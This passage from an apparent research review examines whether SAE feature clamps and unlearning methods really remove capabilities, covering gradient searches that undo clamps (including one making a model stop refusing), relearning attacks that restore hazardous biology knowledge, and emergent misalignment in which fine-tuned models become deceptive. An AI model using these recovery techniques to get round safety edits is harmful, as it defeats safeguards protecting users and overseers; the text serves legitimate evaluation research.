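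In a real model, the clamp leaves far more directions to search. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so clamping 20 features rules out at most 20 directions and leaves at least 748. Larger models have thousands of dimensions. If the gradient in GPT-2 Small pointed in a random direction, the projection would shorten it by little more than 1%. It probably shortens the actual gradient more, because experimenters choose features that affect the behaviour, but the search still has nearly the whole space.

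The constraint also allows some changes that partly undo the clamp. In many SAEs, a feature's encoder direction, which determines when it is active, differs from its decoder direction, which determines what the clamp changes. Suppose the encoder direction is (1, −0.5) and the decoder direction is (1, 0). Adding (1, 2) to the activation leaves the feature's reading unchanged, since 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, but moves the activation by 1 along the direction that the clamp pushed down. Some of the recovery could therefore come from partly undoing the clamp. Forbidding movement along the decoder directions as well would prevent this and still leave more than 700 free dimensions in the GPT-2 example.

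### What came back

The table compares a free search, which may move the clamped features, with the constrained search.

| Test | Valid flips | Free search | Constrained search | Clamped features after constrained search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP (probes for professions and product categories) | Not a single count; average over classes | 81.9% | 74.9% | Average reactivation 0.002, down from 0.013 in the free search |
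| WMDP-Bio (biology questions) | 91 | 91 | 90 | No measured movement |
| IOI (choosing between two names) | 37 | 37 | 37 | 1.6% of features reactivated |

In the free search, 10.3% of the TPP flips recovered without any clamped feature becoming active again, compared with 68.0% in the constrained search. Recovery varied between datasets, from 62.9% on one set of professions to 86.9% on Amazon reviews.

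The TPP result is nevertheless weak evidence that information about the class survived, because a linear probe's score is easy to raise. If $w$ is the probe's weights and $w_\perp$ the part of $w$ perpendicular to the forbidden directions, a vector of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the score by as much as $\varepsilon\lVert w_\perp\rVert$, whatever the text is about. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, the search could make a probe for dentists accept a biography of an architect. If dentists' biographies needed a smaller push than other biographies, that would be evidence that the information survived.

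Cui and colleagues kept only the biology questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, and they counted each order in which the clamp changed the answer as a separate flip. Their 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate, 94.0% to 99.8%, treats the 91 flips as independent. But one question can supply up to 24 flips, so the 91 could come from as few as four questions. The true uncertainty about results on new questions is probably larger.

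For indirect object identification (IOI), the researchers selected SAE features that raised the logit difference in GPT-2 Small, clamped them to zero, and added the vector at the position where the model predicts the name. For 37 successes out of 37, the same type of confidence interval would run from about 91% to 100%.

#### How large a push it took

To check whether recovery depended on a very large vector, Cui and colleagues repeated the constrained search on six flipped biology answers with different limits on the vector's length. None of the six were recovered at a limit of 0 or 2, four were recovered at 5, and all six were recovered at 10. The clamped features did not measurably move at any limit, but in the free search they had moved by 2.25 on average at a limit of 20.

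The sweep shows that the answers did not come back without a push or after the smallest one. It is harder to say whether a push of 10 is small. A useful comparison would be the distance the clamp moves the activation. Clamping a single feature from 10 to −20 along a direction of length 1 moves the activation by 30, so a push of 10 would be a third as long. Recovery would be less surprising if it required a push as long as the one from the clamp. Six answers are also too few to estimate the shape of the curve.

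#### How far the authors take the result

Cui and colleagues describe their results as evidence that recovery paths exist in the settings they tested, not that every SAE edit must have one. Other dictionaries, broader clamps across several layers, or edits trained to resist this kind of search might give different results. The search needs access to activations and gradients and finds a separate vector for each input, so they present it as a diagnostic rather than a ready-made attack.

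### What the reconstruction error carried

Cui and colleagues also tested a clamp that makes a model refuse requests. The model usually stopped refusing, and most of the recovery came through the reconstruction error. The researchers did not trace the recovery in the other three tests, so the biology answers and the names may have returned through unclamped features.

Here, "carried by the reconstruction error" refers to the part of the added vector that remains after subtracting the change it makes to the SAE's reconstruction. The analysis therefore shows where the vector changed the activation, which may not be where the behaviour was originally represented. In the three-number example, the successful vector (0, 0, 1) lies entirely in the reconstruction error, and it would do so even if the original error had been zero.

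Engels and colleagues found structure in SAE reconstruction error, which is still good reason to think that the error can hold useful information. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. The error of the general-purpose SAEs contained more linear structure, which a dictionary could in principle have represented.

As a follow-up, researchers could train an SAE on biology text, find features for some of what the general dictionary missed, clamp those too, and repeat the search. If recovery then needed a much larger push, the missing features were probably part of the route. If a push of the same size still worked, the search would have found another direction, and they would have learned little about where the model stores its knowledge of biology.

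### Uncovering an answer or supplying one

A serious objection to treating recovery as evidence of surviving knowledge is that the loss contains the right answer, so the search may write that answer into the model instead of uncovering one that was already there. This would take little information, since choosing one of four letters takes two bits and choosing one of two names takes one.

A single vector can carry far more than that. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used GPT-2 Small, the same model as in the IOI test. They froze the model's weights, optimised one vector per sentence and added it at a middle layer. The model then reproduced the target sentences almost perfectly, including those up to 128 tokens long. The comparison with Cui and colleagues is loose because Subramani and colleagues did not limit the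 vector's length or restrict its direction, but their task was also much harder than picking a name.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) took this much further in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placing one optimised vector before the text in the model's input. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. This worked equally well for old books, which the model may have seen in training, and for fan fiction published after October 2024, which it could not have seen. One vector could also encode 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Recovering a text this way therefore did not show that the model had already learned it.

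This is a problem for audits of unlearning in general. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the auditor's job as deciding whether particular records were in a model's training data. Soft token attacks optimise input vectors that need not correspond to real words. If such a search can make the model produce any text at all, an auditor who relied on it would answer yes every time.

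#### Routes that the model does not use

In the IOI test, the search could succeed without using the model's name tracking. The added vector enters the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the next word. If it points in the direction that the final linear map converts into "Mary" rather than "John", it could raise the logit difference directly, and it would work just as well in a sentence that mentioned neither name.

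Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler way an intervention can create a route. In their toy network, the activation for an input $x$ is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. For $x = 1$, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose an experimenter copies only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the activation for $x = 3$, which is (3, 0, 3), into the run for $x = 1$. This changes the activation to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 3.

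The experiment only appears to have found where the network stores $x$, because the third coordinate, the only one that normally determines the output, still holds 1. The change works by using a difference in the first coordinate, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call the second direction dormant. They found a real example in GPT-2 Small, where a trained direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit.

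More recent evidence suggests that training an intervention to produce a given answer often exaggerates its effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared trained directions with an untrained reference, copying the entire activation at the same place from another run. In one example, a small Qwen model judged whether a film review was positive or negative. Copying the whole activation at the review's verb from a review with the opposite sentiment moved the judgement 9% as far as changing the review itself, while copying only the part along one trained direction moved it 86% as far.

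A single direction in an activation can have more effect than the whole activation because the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests on six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. They trained the directions with cross-entropy loss on the desired answer, the same kind of loss that Cui and colleagues used for the biology questions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They swapped information between prompts and did not use clamps, so they caution that their numbers don't carry over to ablation.

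#### Why the knowledge probably survived anyway

The objection weakens the search as evidence, but there are other reasons to think these clamps left the knowledge in place. The clamps didn't change the weights, and in the IOI test the model switched to the other name in the sentence, which suggests that it still represented both names.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret dormant directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a reply to Makelov and colleagues that treats such effects as possible evidence of hidden causal structure rather than mere illusions. Whether the route existed before the search may not matter to someone who wants to guarantee that a model can never produce some output. Recovery by any route means the clamped features do not meet the formal definition of a complete bottleneck.

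That definition is a poor test of removal, though, because a set of features could fail it even in a model that had never learned any biology, if a short vector were enough to make the model choose the right letter. A claim that knowledge survived therefore needs a comparison with cases where there was nothing to recover.

### Controls that would separate the two

Cui and colleagues do not report a matched search for wrong answers or a search on a model that never had the knowledge. Both would take fairly little computing time, since the original biology experiment took less than two hours on one GPU.

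#### Searching for a wrong answer

For each flipped biology answer, the experimenter would run the same search again with a wrong option as the target. The target should differ from the option that the clamped model already chooses, because that one needs no push. With the same budget and constraints for both searches, 100 flips might give results like these:

| Right answer reached | Chosen wrong answer reached | What it would suggest |
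|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | At this budget the search can produce any answer, so the test says nothing about knowledge |
| 95 | 15 | The clamped activation still favours the right answer |
| 95 | 60 | It favours the right answer somewhat, but the search can often supply one |
| 20 | 15 | Little remains that this search can find |

If both searches always succeed, the experimenter should lower the budget and compare how much each one needs. In the three-number example, 0.5 is left in the reconstruction error, so any push greater than 0.5 along the third coordinate restores the behaviour. If the error had been zero, the push would have to exceed 1. With a budget of 2, the search would succeed in both cases, which would hide the difference. For the six answers in the budget sweep, it would help to add a second curve showing how many wrong answers the search could produce at budgets of 2, 5 and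 10.

In the IOI test, the clamped model already prefers the wrong name from the sentence, so the control would need a third name that isn't in the sentence. If the search could produce "Paul" as easily as "Mary" for a sentence about Mary and John, producing "Mary" would not show that the model had retained information about her.

#### Searching in a model that never knew

A right answer may also be easier to reach for reasons unrelated to the knowledge being tested, such as clues in the wording of the options. Running the same search on a model that never learned the material would reveal this. With TOFU's invented authors, researchers can make this comparison by training one copy of a model on the authors and leaving another copy untouched.

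The experimenter should compare the two models on questions that both get wrong with about the same confidence. A strong clamp can make a model almost certain of a wrong answer, as in the question about antibiotic resistance in bats, while a model that is only guessing may need a much smaller push to change its answer. If the edited model still needed a smaller push than the other model to reach the right answer, that would be good evidence that some of the capability had survived.

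Adding random vectors of the same length would also be informative, because success would be evidence that the knowledge survives. A random vector contains no information about the answer, so if adding one moved the clamped model to the right option much more often than to the others, the answer must have come from the model or from clues in the question.

In earlier work on steering vectors, Subramani and colleagues ran a similar control. They tried to recover sentences from books, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and strings of random tokens. The real sentences were easiest to recover and the random strings hardest, so the vectors were evidently relying on what the model knew about English. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recounts the same comparison for an older type of network, where recovery of random strings was still nearly perfect up to 28 tokens. Short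 targets, especially single letters, are therefore the least informative.

#### One vector for many questions

Another approach is to keep the test answers out of the search. Cui and colleagues optimise a new vector for each input, but an experimenter could instead find one vector that restores the right answers to half of the flipped questions, then test it unchanged on the other half. All the orderings of a question would have to stay in the same half, or the vector could encode the answer from one ordering and supply it in another. This test is also closer to a real threat, because someone who already has an answer gains nothing by making a model repeat it, but could learn something from a vector that worked on new questions.

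Even if the search succeeded on new questions, the result would still need to be compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a related experiment that used optimised text instead of an added vector. A prefix optimised on seven WMDP-Bio questions raised a base model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 39.9% to 53.8%. The paper concludes that the search can inject knowledge. But the gain was about 177 questions, far more than seven answers could supply directly. The prefix may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, or made it better at multiple-choice tests.

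## Whether further training brings the capability back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. If a suppressed skill returns after a little training, the model may have kept it, or the training may have taught it again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* warns that fine-tuning attacks and optimised prompts can both add new information to an unlearned model, and proposes that evaluations add as little information as possible. A relearning test therefore needs training data that could uncover hidden knowledge without supplying it.

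### Training on some facts and testing others

In 2024, Deeb and Roger met this requirement by keeping the test facts out of the training data:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Divide them at random into a training group $T$ and a test group $V$.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
4. Train the unlearned model on $T$ only.
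5. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

Two of their facts are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the first does not help anyone guess the second. If unlearning erased both, training on the first cannot restore the second. But if unlearning only taught the model to avoid giving such dates, training on some of them may lead it to give the others again.

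The result is a recovery rate, which compares the unlearned model with the original after the same training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

Suppose the unlearned model scores 30% on $V$ before training on $T$ and 72% after, and the original model scores 80% after the same training. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. This rate does not correct for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that guessed at random would score about 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. Subtracting 25 points from each accuracy would lower the unlearned model's rate to 47/55, or 85%, and the guessing model's rate to zero.

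Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions from MMLU, and questions from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP. They filtered the WMDP questions heavily to remove any that relied on the same information as others. They compared three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to predict the text to be forgotten worse and the text to be retained better. They applied each method to ordinary sentences, but retraining and testing both used multiple-choice questions, so a change of format could not explain a low score.

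For these facts, which the model had learned in its original training, recovery rates were above 88% with every unlearning method that kept most of the model's other abilities. Even when RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge of dates.

#### Checks on the test itself

For a fourth dataset, Deeb and Roger invented names and years of birth and taught them to the model before unlearning. Because these facts were invented, they could also take a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and train it on $T$ as a control. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, a little above chance, so training on $T$ revealed little or nothing about $V$. Some of the margin above chance may come from choosing the best result over several learning rates and training lengths.

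They also checked that the test could detect information they knew was present. They trained the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, froze those layers, and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. This is the closest of their experiments to a feature edit, because the early layers still hold the information and a later change hides it.

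With unlearning applied to the whole model, RMU again had a high recovery rate on the birthdays, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Knowledge added by a short extra round of training may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Results on TOFU's invented authors may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it would on real knowledge. The birthday result also depended on the version of the dataset. Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version, which had a few duplicate names.

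A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering those in $T$ might not uncover those in $V$. The design also doesn't work for skills, because training on some problems improves performance on others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this for coding.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that the rise in accuracy during retraining is hard to interpret when unlearning methods start from different scores. A model that rises from 30% to 60% gains more than one that rises from 50% to 65%, but the second ends up more accurate. The paper compares the accuracy after retraining of versions that had nearly equal accuracy before it.

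### Training on unrelated text

Another way to avoid giving away the answers is to train on text about something else. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained unlearned models on ordinary web pages for 1,000 steps. They tested RMU and LLMU, which trains a model to predict the forget text badly while keeping its output on other text close to the original's. These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions:

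| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |

In related tests on general biology, 100 steps were usually enough for full recovery. So little general text is very unlikely to teach a model specialist biology, so the recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. The scores after unlearning were also far below the 25% expected from guessing, mostly because the models often failed to choose an option. Llama 3 with LLMU got 3% of all questions right, but 59% of those it answered.

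*Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests a mechanism for such failures. Unlearning can create what the paper calls spurious unlearning neurons, which suppress the target knowledge but leave it intact. Later fine-tuning tends to make a model lose some of what it learned before, which can include this suppression.

An attacker need not have chosen the text used for retraining. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires only that the text give no direct information about the test questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a driver of recovery, so text that resembles the forgotten material in form might restore it even if the subject is different. The paper also describes the right control, giving the same further training to a model trained from scratch without the forget set. If only the unlearned model can reproduce the material afterward, it did not learn that material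 from the retraining.

### When forgetting is reversible

Xu, Yue and colleagues studied the effects of many unlearning requests in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. The ideal is forgetting that is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

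The main experiments used Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, and a forget set of research abstracts and computer code. The table shows the results after 100 successive unlearning requests with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget text badly and does nothing to preserve its performance on other text. Retraining used the whole forget set. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights.

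| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: retrained | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model appeared to have lost nearly everything, but retraining restored what it had lost. At the highest rate, the loss was permanent, and the model was useless for anything else. RMU showed a similar pattern at the middle rate, where retraining raised accuracy on the forget set from 22.1% to 78.5%.

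These results are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining data contained the test material. Some retrained models scored as high as 83.8% on the forget set, above the original model's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and relearning may together have improved the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that training on the forget set taught the model more about it.

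#### What kind of text, and how much

Xu and colleagues also varied the retraining data, starting from a model that gradient ascent had reduced to 0% on the forget set. Amounts of retraining data are relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
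| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a small part of the forget set restored accuracy much faster than training on other text. Recovery after training on unrelated text may not mean that the model still remembered the documents. The model was so damaged beforehand that this text may have repaired its general ability to predict language and code. If accuracy here means the share of tokens predicted correctly, as the choice of abstracts and code suggests, even a model that had never seen these documents would get many tokens right, and the comparison with the original model cannot show how many.

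The same researchers tried to recover the forget set without retraining, using rephrased prompts, a jailbreak, five worked examples, and weights stored at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, while retraining raised it to 78.2%. A customer who could only send prompts would have recovered almost nothing, but someone with the weights could restore the model's performance by retraining it.

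#### A case that mostly held

Xu and colleagues found one "seemingly irreversible" case without a total collapse. They combined WAGLE, which directs unlearning at the weights with the most influence on the forget set, with training to protect the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on text from the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. With a stronger version, accuracy fell to 27.8% and rose to 31.5% after training on unrelated text. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 10 to 14 points, and much of that loss remained after retraining.

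These runs did not retrain on the forget set, and in the main experiments retraining on a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The result therefore shows resistance to someone who lacks the forgotten material. Such a person also has the most to gain from recovering it.

Xu and colleagues propose measuring how far a model's average activations have moved from the original model's, along the two directions in which the original's activations vary most at each layer. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the average distance was about 10 to 12 before successful recoveries and 133 before the failed one. Distances are not reliably comparable between methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model at a distance of 2.6 after gradient ascent recovered to 77.2%, while one at 1.3 after a different method recovered only to 43.6%.

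### From weight edits to feature edits

These experiments all tested unlearning methods that change a model's weights, not SAE clamps, so their recovery rates should not be applied to clamps. Anyone who has the weights can remove a run-time clamp without any training, so a relearning test would add no information about whether they could recover the capability.

The test makes more sense when a company keeps a clamp on a hosted model but lets customers fine-tune it. Training could then change the earlier layers to carry the information along directions the clamp doesn't cover, or change the later layers to use what the clamp leaves behind. Deeb and Roger's design would work with little change. Researchers would train the clamped model on half of the facts and test it on the other half, then repeat this with the same clamp on a model that never knew the facts. Evidence from deleted neurons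 and from features blocked during training gives some idea of what might happen.

### Concepts that return in other neurons

Retraining lets a network build new routes to a capability, unlike the self-repair that follows an ablation within a single run. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using three small models they had trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained each model on the labelling task.

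Pruning DistilBERT, a compact language model, lowered its F1 score on the task from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised the score to 0.915, and eight passes raised it to 0.928. Before pruning, neurons that responded strongly to place names were most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier.

Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something related before. One was originally most active on words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two retraining passes it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight it responded to "Bronze" again and to several words about places. A list of concept neurons made before retraining would not have included this neuron.

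The recovery is good evidence that a network can rebuild a concept elsewhere, but weak evidence that the concept survived the pruning. The retraining data had labels for place names, so it taught the concept directly. The models first learned the task in three passes through the same data and recovered it in two, so relearning was not much faster. A useful comparison would be to prune the same neurons from a model that had never learned the task and measure how quickly it reached the same performance.

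The pruning also did not always target the neurons that mattered most for performance. In DistilGPT2, another compact model, removing the concept neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues argue that the random baseline supports their account because the models recovered more slowly from random pruning, but random pruning had also done more damage, so the models had further to recover.

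### Blocking features while a model learns

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, ICML 2026) comes closer to the question about SAE features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to give incorrect financial advice may also become deceptive or encourage crime. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice without the wider misbehaviour, which is a demanding test because the two are so similar.

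#### Choosing 20 features

They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20. First they trained a copy of the model on financial advice until it became misaligned, then narrowed down the features in three stages:

1. Run the original and the misaligned model on 44 prompts and compare average activations. Keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
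2. Push the original model along each feature's direction to see whether it becomes misaligned, and push the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it improves. Keep the best 40 from each group.
3. Find the strongest push for each feature that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Rank the features by their effect at that strength and keep the top 20.

The first stage finds only changes that accompany misalignment, while the second and third test for causes. These causal tests made a clear difference. Blocking the 20 features whose activations had changed most reduced misalignment only partly, and blocking 20 random features did not reduce it.

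#### The penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained the original model on the financial advice again, with a penalty for moving these features in the harmful direction. Let $z_k$ be the activation of feature $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. $\mathcal{K}^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $\mathcal{K}^-$ those that fall. The penalty is an average over the tokens the model is learning to produce:

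$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\right]$$

The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If a feature in $\mathcal{K}^+$ has an activation of 2 in the original model, a rise to 5 adds 9 to the sum, while a fall to 1 adds nothing. Unlike a clamp, the penalty applies only during training, so the features can vary freely afterwards.

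#### What one pass of training did

Two language models judged the answers to 29 new prompts. The original model gave no misaligned answers. After one pass through the 5,900 training examples without a penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, 21% were misaligned, and with $\lambda$ at 100,000, the strongest setting, 2.8% were. Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, and 12% of answers at the strongest setting were incoherent, but this could explain at most 12 points of the 37-point fall from 40%.

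Training only the layers up to layer 20 gave a better result. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, with almost no increase in incoherence, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. Blocking the same 20 features at a moderate strength also reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, including bad medical and legal advice.

#### The return of misalignment

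Misalignment rose again over further training passes, even with strong penalties. With $\lambda$ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the constraint still held on the training text.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The SAE's features might have changed their meaning as the model changed. The layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't reach, might have learned to produce misalignment on their own. Or the earlier layers might have learned to carry it through layer 20 along directions outside the 20 blocked features.

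They think a change of meaning is unlikely, because earlier work found that SAE features usually stay stable under fine-tuning and because the SAE still reconstructed the layer's activations well. Good reconstruction is only weak evidence, since a feature could help reconstruct activations equally well even if later layers used it differently.

The evidence against the later layers being the source of the returning misalignment is stronger. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the rest, misalignment still returned. In the model that gave 32% misaligned answers, they then replaced the layer 20 activation for each generated token with the original model's. None of the answers were then misaligned or incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The later layers kept their new weights, so they evidently could not produce the misalignment without a signal already present at layer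 20. In a separate test on the prompt's tokens, replacing activations at earlier layers reduced misalignment more than replacing them at later ones.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the new route by repeating the feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still induce or reduce misalignment. The new features averaged 14 percentage points on a score that adds these two effects, compared with 24 for the original set. Blocking a combined set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training.

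Together, these tests suggest that other directions at layer 20 are responsible, with input from earlier layers, but they do not completely rule out the original 20 features. The penalty is computed only on the training text, so its low value doesn't show that those features stayed inactive on the evaluation prompts. Replacing the whole activation at layer 20 also replaces those features, so that test can't separate their effect from that of other directions. Measuring the 20 features on the evaluation prompts would settle this. The success of the larger set is also ambiguous, because the researchers found elsewhere that blocking more features usually reduces misalignment and that the source of the features makes little difference. A set of 100 chosen only from the first search would be a fairer comparison.

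The experiment stopped a model from acquiring a trait rather than removing one it already had. The original model gave no misaligned answers on the test, although pushing it along certain features could make it give them. Throughout training, the financial examples also rewarded behaviour close to what the researchers wanted to prevent. The result is therefore good evidence that training can get around a fixed set of features, but little evidence about whether an existing capability would survive a feature edit.

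### How much training counts as recovery

A quick return is better evidence of survival than a slow one, and a ratio makes the comparison with learning from nothing precise. If the edited model needs $n_{\text{edited}}$ training steps to reach some score, and a comparable model that never had the capability needs $n_{\text{new}}$, then

$$r = \frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a new model needs 1,000 training steps to learn the capability. An edited model that needs 50 has a ratio of 0.05 and probably kept most of what the capability requires. If the edited model needs 900 steps, the ratio is 0.9, and the extra training may have taught the capability again. Both models should train on the same data, each at its best learning rate.

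The experiments differ greatly by this standard. Doshi and Stickland's models usually recovered within 100 steps of training on text that would probably never have taught them the answers, so their ratio must be close to zero. The ratio must also be close to zero for Deeb and Roger's held-out facts, because no amount of training on $T$ could teach $V$. Lo and colleagues' pruned models needed almost as much training as the original task had taken. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment took about two passes to reach 32% with the penalty and one pass to reach 40% without it. The penalty slowed learning, and there is no sign that the model was quickly recovering something it already had.

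Even "long" training can require little compute. Two passes take only about 185 steps at the batch size Ustaomeroglu and Qu used. Someone deciding whether to release a model would care how little training is needed, even if that training taught the trait anew instead of restoring it.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that a capability was removed, because some defences make a model harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, one such defence, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. A test with one standard setting might have missed this, so a claim of removal should be based on the fastest recovery found in a serious search over training settings.

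## Edits designed to remove more

Clamping SAE features doesn't change the model's weights, so the edit lasts only while the SAE is attached. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) note in *SAEmnesia*, a paper on image generators, that detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. They count this reversibility as an advantage, but it makes the edit useless as a safeguard for a model that anyone can download. Researchers have therefore tried to write feature edits into the weights, and to aim other edits at the parts of a model where knowledge first enters the computation.

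### Writing a feature edit into the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced a method called PISCES that edits the MLP blocks, where earlier work had found that models store many facts. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The numbers $a_i$ depend on the input, but each $v_i$ is a row of the block's output matrix and so part of the weights. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can therefore also decompose the vectors $v_i$, which shows which concepts each one writes into the residual stream. The method has five steps:

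1. Convert each SAE feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Keep the features whose highest or lowest tokens mostly concern the target concept, and have a person check the list.
2. Run every $v_i$ through the SAE. For each chosen feature $f$, record its activation $m_f^i$ on each vector and its largest activation on any of them, $\hat{m}_f$.
3. Select the vectors for which $m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat{m}_f$, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
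4. Set the feature's activation on those vectors to $-\mu\,\hat{m}_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit, and decode the result.
5. Write the new vectors into the model in place of the old ones.

If a feature's largest activation is 10, with $\tau = 0.4$ and $\mu = 1$, the method sets the feature's activation to −10 on every vector where it is at least 4. It leaves a vector with an activation of 3 unchanged, so that vector keeps its share of the concept. Lowering $\tau$ would include that vector, but the method would then decode more vectors, and the small reconstruction errors in them add up.

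Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, uranium and golf, from small Gemma and Llama models and asked 50 open questions about each concept. To test recovery, they fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept after removing passages that contained answers. The table compares PISCES with RMU and with MEMIT, which rewrites individual facts in the weights. Figures are percentages of the original model's score.

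| Model and method | Target concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Target concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |

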